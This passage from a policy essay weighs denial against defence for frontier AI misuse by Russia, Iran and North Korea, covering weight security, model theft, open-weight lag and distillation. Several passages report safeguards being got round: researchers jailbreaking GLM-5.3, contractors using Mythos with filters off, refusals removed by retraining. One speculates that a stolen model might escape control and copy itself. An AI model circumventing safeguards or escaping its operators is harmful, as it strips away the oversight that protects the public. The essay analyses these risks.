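Countries would also accept denial more readily if they were offered something in return. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Record explains, countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. Hatz describes a comparable plan for AI, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that stay out. Hendrycks mentions benefit sharing too, but as a condition for building superintelligence much later. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control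 of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Today's Russian government could easily see a worldwide chip register the same way.

### Security against terrorists before security against superpowers

Hendrycks advises AI companies to guard their model weights mainly against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, and to worry less about superpowers. On the five-level scale that security specialists use for model weights, this means reaching level 3 or 4. He considers level 5, which should withstand a determined operation by a leading state, much less important.

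Hendrycks's reasons are mostly practical. He told Frazier and colleagues that one undiscovered flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging program, could let Chinese spies read nearly everything at the main American developers. More than a tenth of the top researchers there are Chinese nationals, and Beijing could pressure their families. Dismissing all these researchers would badly damage the companies. Hendrycks also thinks rivals are less likely to panic if they can see into each other's projects, and cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries accepted mutual inspection.

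Russian and North Korean hackers fall somewhere between terrorists and superpowers, and Hendrycks's advice would protect a company better against North Korea than against Russia. North Koreans who work remotely under false names are an insider threat, so a company that follows the advice would make their task harder. Russia's intelligence services are closer to China's in skill, and they could also exploit any flaw that a company leaves open because China would get in anyway.

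A model that China had stolen might also spread to others, since thieves who could not break into an American company could try the Chinese institution that held the copy. Beijing would have its own reasons to guard a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, but it might be less careful with one used mainly to break into Western networks.

### What American and Chinese experts agree on

The plan depends on the two leaders wanting the same thing, and there is some evidence that they do. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Four participants, two from each side, wrote about the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposed common safety guidelines for releasing models, so that criminals could not pick the laxer country's product.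 Chan also wanted the two governments to share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and to set up hotlines in case a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

The Chinese replies are broadly favourable. Zheng Lefeng, answering Chan, thinks cooperation here is easier than on most security questions because neither country has to restrain its own AI development. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with small, specific steps, such as parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. These experts' views bind neither government. Zheng says the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Michael O'Hanlon, the other American, doubts that such measures will be enough while the major powers are using advanced technologies against each other.

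A larger difficulty is that these experts describe a shared interest in stopping terrorists and criminals, not in restricting Russia, Iran or North Korea. Zheng observes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed mainly at states and hindered terrorists indirectly, by making governments control material on their own territory. But Zheng advises against comprehensive technology denial for AI, and Qi fears that broad restrictions would hold back poorer countries. Beijing could accept everything in Chan's essay and keep selling AI to Moscow and Tehran.

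Washington had similar trouble with its own allies in the 1990s. Klare wrote for MERIP that by 1998 none of them had accepted the idea of a rogue state or agreed to join the American sanctions on Iran. A plan that named only terrorists would probably win more support in Beijing, but it would leave out the states with the best hackers.

### The charge of threat inflation

Critics have long suspected that rogue states were useful to the people who warned about them. In the MERIP account, Powell needed a new threat in 1989 to protect the armed forces from deep cuts, and looked for one months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Pentagon planners then assumed that future enemies would be as strong as Iraq was in 1990, with thousands of tanks, though by 1998 Iraq itself had about a third of that strength. William Perry, Aspin's successor, said illicit demand for nuclear and chemical technology came primarily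 from the rogues, but in 1998 India and Pakistan, which were not classed as rogues, tested nuclear weapons.

Robert Litwak, a former official on the National Security Council, thought the list of rogue states was political. According to the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book*, he said Cuba was on it because of the influence of Cuban-American voters, while Syria and Pakistan were left off because Washington needed their help. Once officials had called a country a rogue, they found it politically hard to do anything except isolate it. The worst result came in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons that he turned out not to have.

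AI gives people new reasons to exaggerate the threat from terrorists. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway is often cited as an example of what terrorists might do with better technology. The cult behind it had money and trained chemists, but the attack killed 13 people, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle to killing more. Qi argues in the collection with Chan that AI is most dangerous in combination with other failures, such as poor supervision of laboratories, and that recognising this helps to avoid alarmism.

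The record of past warnings is mixed, however, and a general with a budget to defend may still be right about the danger. Inspectors who went into Iraq after the 1991 war found a secret nuclear programme far larger than Washington had suspected. In 1998 Klare counted North Korea among the rogue states that were not menacing enough, and it now has missiles that can reach all of the United States.

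How much exaggeration matters also depends on how much of a burden the response imposes. Lieber and Press argued in the Belfer Center brief that the risk of a nuclear handover was too small to justify drastic steps such as a military strike. By that standard, AI safeguards and better-guarded weights are fairly easy to defend, since they impose little burden compared with a war and are useful against any thief. A worldwide chip register would be more burdensome and would restrict many countries that threaten nobody, so it needs better evidence about what terrorists and hostile governments could do with the chips.

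## The case that capabilities will spread and defence must come first

A chip register would also have to cover more owners every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a direct reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Helen Toner therefore rejects denial as a long-term plan. She accepts that terrorists with a capable model could kill thousands or millions, but doubts that anyone can keep such models from spreading for more than a couple of years. She would rather assume that they will spread, and use the time before they do to build defences.

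### Why a lasting ban gets harder every year

Toner's main reason is that it gets cheaper to match an ability once somebody has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its computing cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

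Toner then imagines a world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors only need to track large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is developing in a similar way, since a job that needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years.

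### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner thinks the adaptation buffer is valuable because, while it lasts, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan how an economy would recover from a very large cyber attack. To defend against pandemics, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not a specialist in either field.

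Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the spread by keeping their newest models private and publishing equivalents months or years later. Researchers can give earlier warning, for instance by running trials that measure how much a model helps people work towards a biological weapon. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do so.

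She does accept some nonproliferation as a way of buying time. When she presses people who call for more, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two, and she thinks they would be more persuasive if they said so. By contrast, she reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Bernardi and colleagues laid the academic groundwork before this exchange. They separated policies that affect which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from "adaptation", which assumes capabilities will spread and reduces the harm. They compare this to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for a hotter world. Adaptation can work at three points. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, international agreements to prosecute them could discourage the attempt, better software could make it fail, and backup power in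 hospitals could keep patients alive if it succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work.

Putting defence first is attractive when the worry is Russia, Iran or North Korea because nobody has to decide which governments are rogues. A hospital's backup generator is just as useful whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded one or trained its own. But the protection would be uneven. Iran's hackers already do best against weak targets, and better American software security may lead them to attack more of those.

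### A single chokepoint

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more political case against denial in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call denial brittle because it relies entirely on controlling access to the model. If a breakthrough makes training cheap, a society with no other defences is left unprotected. Resilience puts obstacles in many places. Someone with a plan for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

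Kapoor and Narayanan also expect denial to escalate. They think hostile states can match frontier models within months, so chip controls alone would not keep a dangerous capability from them for long. A government determined to keep it from them would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and would need a licensing system to decide who could release what. They ask supporters of denial to say in advance where they would stop.

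Events in Washington this June partly support them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Anthropic's Mythos model worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted models to go through something like drug approval. But officials lifted both restrictions at the end of the month, so the escalation was fast but, so far, temporary. Leicht and Phillips-Robins blame a lack of preparation, because a government with no tests or trained staff ready has few options besides a ban.

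The essay's historical examples vary in quality. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But encryption's spread was good for security because it mostly protects the people who use it. Nobody can assume the same of a model that designs pathogens. Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer match to AI. Anyone can download them, and they have long been far better than any unaided person at some of this work. Defenders have gained a lot from these tools because defenders know their own systems best. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

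They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The American federal government is bad at all three, whereas a president can restrict a few companies alone. This seems to me the weakest point in their case, because if resilience is politically harder than denial, a country that rejects denial may end up with neither.

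### Where adaptation may not be enough

Toner limits her argument to misuse of fixed capabilities. Export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many countries can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed at the frontier. She doubts that security features in chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

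She exempts loss of control for a different reason, which is that people have adapted to dangerous tools in bad hands many times but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual kind of loss of control, in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it seems to make them more efficiently. Requiring human approval for important decisions could help with that, but it would do little about a system that nobody could overrule.

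Toner also worries about speed. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil and perhaps superintelligent systems, she would not "particularly like our chances". Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access for a short time may help defenders. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much defenders can get done during a delay, which events in 2026 tested.

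### Project Glasswing as a deliberate buffer

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits, which are working methods of breaking into a system through a software flaw. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

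Assessments differ on how far ahead the model was. The security specialist Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that it was better than others at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real improvement in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploitation matters most to an attacker, so Anthropic had a reason to hold the model back even if Schneier is right about finding flaws.

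Companies that own their code patched it quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Patching was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in it by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 75. That was partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

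When the project was almost five months old, fewer than 10% of its 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). At that pace, reporting them all would take over four years. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, though its dashboard said 421. Many of the findings are probably minor or mistaken. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. But somebody still has to check each finding, and Garrity identifies this human work as the bottleneck.

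### How the buffer ended

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, on 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced one, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Z.ai kept to its timetable, the buffer ended around 28 August, about 20 weeks after it began.

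Z.ai's two-week buffer gave the public little protection afterwards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The timing fit an earlier pattern. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier for earlier open-weight models.

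Better forecasting, Toner's other way to gain time, did not help much here. In *GLM-5.3*, the model's documentation, Z.ai reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". All the improvement came from post-training on the same base model its predecessor used, so a government watching for large new pre-training runs would have seen no sign of it.

The episode also only partly fits Toner's cost argument. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls by only about 37% in five months, which is not enough for a small laboratory to afford to train a model like this. The buffer ended because a company that could already afford to train such a model chose to publish it. Falling costs would have ended it eventually, but if Beijing had forbidden publication and nobody had stolen the weights, defenders might have had much longer. The bargain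 with China that Hendrycks wants could therefore help more than the uranium analogy suggests.

A longer buffer would have left some defenders waiting longer for advanced tools. The journalists Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Glasswing's record supports this argument to some extent, since the people with the largest backlog had the fewest staff.

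### Twenty weeks against the time that repairs take

This was a useful amount of time for software whose makers can update it quickly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think those companies may have needed only a few weeks. Flaws in open-source software take longer to fix. Anthropic says a serious one takes two weeks to patch on average, and by convention finders then wait about 45 days before publishing details so that users can update. The whole process takes about two months, so only flaws reported by the end of June could have gone through it before GLM-5.3 became available.

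Power stations, water companies and hospitals had less time to prepare, because most of them were hardly represented in Glasswing until Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June. That left at most 87 days, slightly less than the 90 days the industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw before publishing it. The operators then have to install the patches on equipment that they often can't switch off. That work will probably take years, much longer than the five-month head start.

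So far the results look bad but not catastrophic. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument, though nervously, and notes that the trouble has mainly affected companies running large digital products.

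The lack of visible disasters doesn't show whether the buffer worked. Defenders may have fixed the worst flaws in time, or Anthropic may have overestimated the danger. It is also weaker evidence about states than about criminals, who usually want money soon. Russia already keeps access to American networks for later use, and its intelligence services would have no reason to reveal a new way in before they needed it.

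### Why medical defences have to start earlier

Five months is too short for a new vaccine. The first Western authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, and the developers were building on years of earlier research. Manufacturing enough for everyone took longer still. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments must start building biological defences before the dangerous models exist, because waiting for a developer's warning would leave too little time.

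Protective equipment and disease monitoring suit this approach best, since a government can pay for them without knowing which pathogen is coming. Companies could also extend DNA screening fairly quickly, but it would mainly stop amateurs. A government with its own laboratories may be able to make the DNA itself, so masks and early detection would matter more against a state.

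## Whether a state far behind could steal and run a frontier model

A government that cannot train a frontier model might steal one. It would have to get the weights and enough chips to run them, and the stolen model would fall behind as the leaders built better ones. Falling behind matters less to a state that wants help with a pathogen or with breaking into a power grid, because it doesn't need the newest model for that.

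The weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both small by today's standards. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. Companies find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

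### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. From this they defined five security levels, each including all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
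| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual hackers, or capable groups making little effort |
| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
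| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same leading services, on the handful of targets they care about most |

The levels sort attackers by resources and effort, so one intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows. The leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a few top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version of a detailed standard for that level, appeared only in May 2026.

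RAND's specialists mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed much more about what would stop a state. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against everybody, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

### The December reviews

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

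Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can miss both protections and weaknesses. But Anthropic's risk report in August described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no frontier developer was secure enough against them. Anthropic had also presented its protection of the weights as a defence against non-state attackers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A separate analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies in general at roughly level 3.

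A company at level 3 is exposed to anyone who can mount the attacks that level 4 should stop. Most of the alarm has been about China, but RAND's description of those attackers covers many of the world's intelligence agencies. Russia's surely fit it, but it is less clear whether North Korea's do. RAND lists North Korea's alleged spending on cyber operations, $400 million to $800 million a year, beside American and Chinese figures as a sign of what well-resourced states invest. That estimate is old and uncertain, since it goes back to a 2015 BBC report about a defector.

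If a company is "just below" level 3, that shortfall may matter more for North Korea than the distance to level 4. RAND's measures against insiders begin at level 3, and it calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. A company just short of level 3 may therefore be weak against insiders, the kind of intruder North Korea has the most practice in placing.

AI companies' security will probably remain weak for some time. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen thinks better security would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These measures could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require more of the companies, which suggests she does not expect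 competition alone to improve security.

### What each state could bring to a theft

Of the three, Russia has the best record of breaking into large, well-defended organisations. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter several American government departments. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same service had read some of its senior managers' email and later gained access to some of its source code. Microsoft has been defending itself against spies for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic. Model weights are much larger than source code, though, and RAND notes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to detect.

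Russia also has a new motive to steal from AI companies. According to Faisal, the National Security Agency warned on 2 December that recent discoveries at these companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, and that adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Russian intelligence would value those discoveries highly, but they would probably fit in a few documents, so a spy who wanted them might not bother stealing the model weights.

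There is little public evidence about Russian recruitment of insiders at AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data company that works for the American military. In 2020 another Russian offered a Tesla employee $1 million to help plant malicious software. The employee reported the offer, and prosecutors did not connect the Russian to his government. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently take the danger seriously, since both have hired from American intelligence, and some of those Anthropic hired monitor its staff.

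North Korea's most distinctive asset is its remote workers. Collins (2026), in *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, reports that North Korean hackers hold jobs at Western technology firms and send their salaries home. An Arizona woman helped such workers pose as Americans at more than 300 companies, according to the Justice Department. In 2025 the department also described a scheme that gave someone overseas access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Anthropic's stock market filing, quoted by Constantin, says that people with false identities have sought jobs at the company and that it expects more of them. The quoted passage names no country, but the practice is typical of North Korea.

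A North Korean worker who gets hired would still find it hard to reach the weights. At level 3, employees should reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions should need more than one person's approval. Some of RAND's specialists would limit access to a few dozen people. A junior remote programmer is unlikely to be one of them, and most of North Korea's workers seem to be after wages. But they could give their government's more skilled hackers a starting point inside the company.

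An infiltrator might also use a model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models without permission. One was Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous questions about biology. A North Korean in the same job could have asked a great many questions in that time. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it in April.

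Iran seems the least capable of the three countries of stealing a frontier model. Its hackers do best against poorly defended targets, and the war has left it with little money. It has had some success with insiders. In 2019 American prosecutors charged Monica Witt, a former Air Force intelligence specialist who had defected to Iran, with helping it target her old colleagues. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff, and Iran could threaten the relatives of engineers who have emigrated. This might give Iran an opportunity that its hackers could not create.

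Past records may be a poor guide, because AI is making attacks easier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that hackers with AI can work faster and attack more widely with fewer resources. The researchers behind RAND's levels argue in an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers who have little money or staff. Defenders can use the same models, and breaking into a company's network doesn't mean reaching its weights. But it would be rash to assume that North Korea or Iran will remain as limited as they were when RAND made its estimates in 2024.

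### No confirmed theft

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that Russia, Iran or North Korea has stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have been the work of a hostile state.

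The lack of public reports of a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A successful thief would also want to keep the theft secret. There is similarly weak evidence in the fact that Russia's best-known companies still build on Chinese models and complain about their lack of chips. One would expect this if Russia had stolen nothing, but also if its intelligence services had stolen a model, since they would be unlikely to share it with companies.

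### How many chips a stolen model needs

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them:

chips needed = number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory of each chip

A model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill about 2 terabytes, which is consistent with RAND's description of frontier models as reaching terabytes in size. Holding one copy would take at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips also need room for the text the model is processing, so 32 chips, or four servers with eight each, is a more realistic number.

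The 32 chips needed to run the model would cost just under $1 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in about 2,000 times as much in 2025. Sanctions would force North Korea to use smugglers, but Russia has already smuggled in thousands of chips. A model five times as large would need about 160 chips. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the number of chips needed but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

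One copy can do a useful amount of work. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations per weight, or 4 × 10¹² operations here. If each chip is as fast as an H100 but only 10% of its top speed goes into useful work, the 32 chips perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is enough to produce 800 tokens, or about 600 words, every second. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, one copy can run 16 agents at once. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so one copy of such a model could run more agents.

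Sixteen agents working day and night could greatly help a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory, but they could not serve a whole country. A thousand copies would need 32,000 chips, more than three times the number that Sberbank has reportedly gathered. Even if all of Sberbank's chips had enough memory and were as fast as an H100, they could run only about 280 copies, enough for about 4,500 agents. Leading developers could use far more agents to find and fix the flaws that the stolen copies were looking for.

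The thief would also need engineers to get the model working. A developer that runs its models on chips designed by Google or Amazon will have written its software for those chips, and the engineers would have to adapt or replace it to run the model on other chips. Russian companies have relevant experience because they already work with large Chinese models. North Korea and Iran would probably take longer, but the engineering work seems more likely to delay them than to stop them.

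### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model starts to fall behind as soon as it is taken. Under the earlier assumptions about training runs and methods, the leaders will be 7.5 times beyond it after one year and about 56 times beyond it after two, though that matters little for a risk that requires only a fixed level of capability. The thief gets no updates and no help from the people who know the model's faults. It can retrain the model for particular jobs with modest computing power, but it cannot train the next model.

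A state far behind might try to steal the knowledge behind the next frontier model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, points out that research methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, rather than kept in a single file that a company can lock away. A spy may learn something valuable from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. So methods are probably easier to steal than weights. But the state would still need chips to use a better training method, which would mainly help it gain sooner an ability that the leaders already have.

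Repeated theft would work better than a single theft. An intruder who stayed hidden in a developer's network might be able to take each new model as it appeared. This would suit Russia, which has a habit of keeping its access to American networks for later use. But each theft would risk discovery, after which the company would presumably become much harder to steal from.

### A model without its safeguards

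A stolen copy comes without the developer's filters and account checks, because these are separate from the weights. This is also why the contractors could use Mythos Preview with its biological filters off. Retraining can remove the model's own refusals. The developer can't see what the thief asks the copy or switch it off.

Some evidence suggests that these protections matter. In the hacking cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking, though it may have missed some. If the finding is roughly right, the safeguards are keeping known attackers away from the company's best hacking models, and theft would remove that barrier for at least the thief.

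Theft also weakens the argument that states far behind in AI can't cause frontier risks. For the first months after a theft, the thief may have a model as capable as any in the world, perhaps one its developer considered too dangerous to release. A hacking unit would want to connect the model to outside networks and let it act with little supervision, which a careful developer would avoid. If the model escaped its operators' control, a few dozen chips would limit what it could do at first. They would limit it less if it copied itself onto other people's computers.

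### Theft by China and then transfer

China is the country most likely to steal a frontier model, so a state far behind might get a copy that China hands over or loses, instead of stealing one from an American company. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 50% chance that China steals a model in the next few years and a 5% chance that it then gives a copy to Russia, Russia has a 2.5% chance of getting one this way. Russia's chance of stealing one directly is probably higher than that, given the security reviews and its record against Microsoft.

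China seems unlikely to deliberately pass a stolen frontier model to Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would be giving away an advantage it had taken risks to get, and if Russia were careless, the United States might learn of the original theft. China has so far been reluctant even to promise Sberbank its most advanced chips. ODNI has also found that dealings among the four governments are limited, which makes a transfer less likely. There is no public evidence that China has given a stolen frontier model to any of the other three.

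North Korea might instead steal a copy from whoever held it in China, where many North Korean remote workers live. A Chinese intelligence agency would probably guard its copy well, but a company that had received one for research might not. Iran may be more likely to get a copy by transfer than by direct theft, mainly because it has so little chance of stealing one itself. If Beijing wanted to help Russia, Iran or North Korea, it would have little need to share a stolen model, since Chinese companies already publish strong models of their own, some of which were trained on outputs from American ones.

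## What freely downloadable models already give these states

Russia, Iran and North Korea don't need to steal models that developers have already published. How much these models help a government's hackers depends on how good the models are and whether the hackers know how to use them.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take the best open-weight model on a given day and count how long ago a closed model first matched its score on some set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so without the Chinese releases the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

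A figure for a single day can mislead, because the lag grows until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months. It used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resamplings of the test results. When it required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

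Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 through its own tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* each give an estimate for hacking alone.

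| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4's general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
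| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models up to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The private tests give good reason to distrust the lowest figures, because developers can tune a model to questions it has seen, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more than closed developers. The comparisons also exclude some of the best closed models, which their developers have not released. A fair estimate of the lag at the end of 2026 is three to eight months in general, and about six or seven for hacking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025.

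Even an eight-month lag is far shorter than the 2.9 years that, on the earlier assumptions, a state with 10,000 chips would need to train a model of today's standard by itself. If a state downloads its models, its lag depends on what companies elsewhere decide to publish and hardly at all on its own shortage of chips.

### How distillation shortens the lag

Chinese companies stay this close with much less compute partly through distillation, which means training their own models on a closed model's answers. The closed model's developer has already done the trial and error that led to good answers, so these companies can skip most of it.

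In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They bought access through grey-market middlemen called transfer stations, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They also got models to reveal their step-by-step reasoning, which teaches the model being trained more than an answer alone does.

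The copying can be quick. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later.

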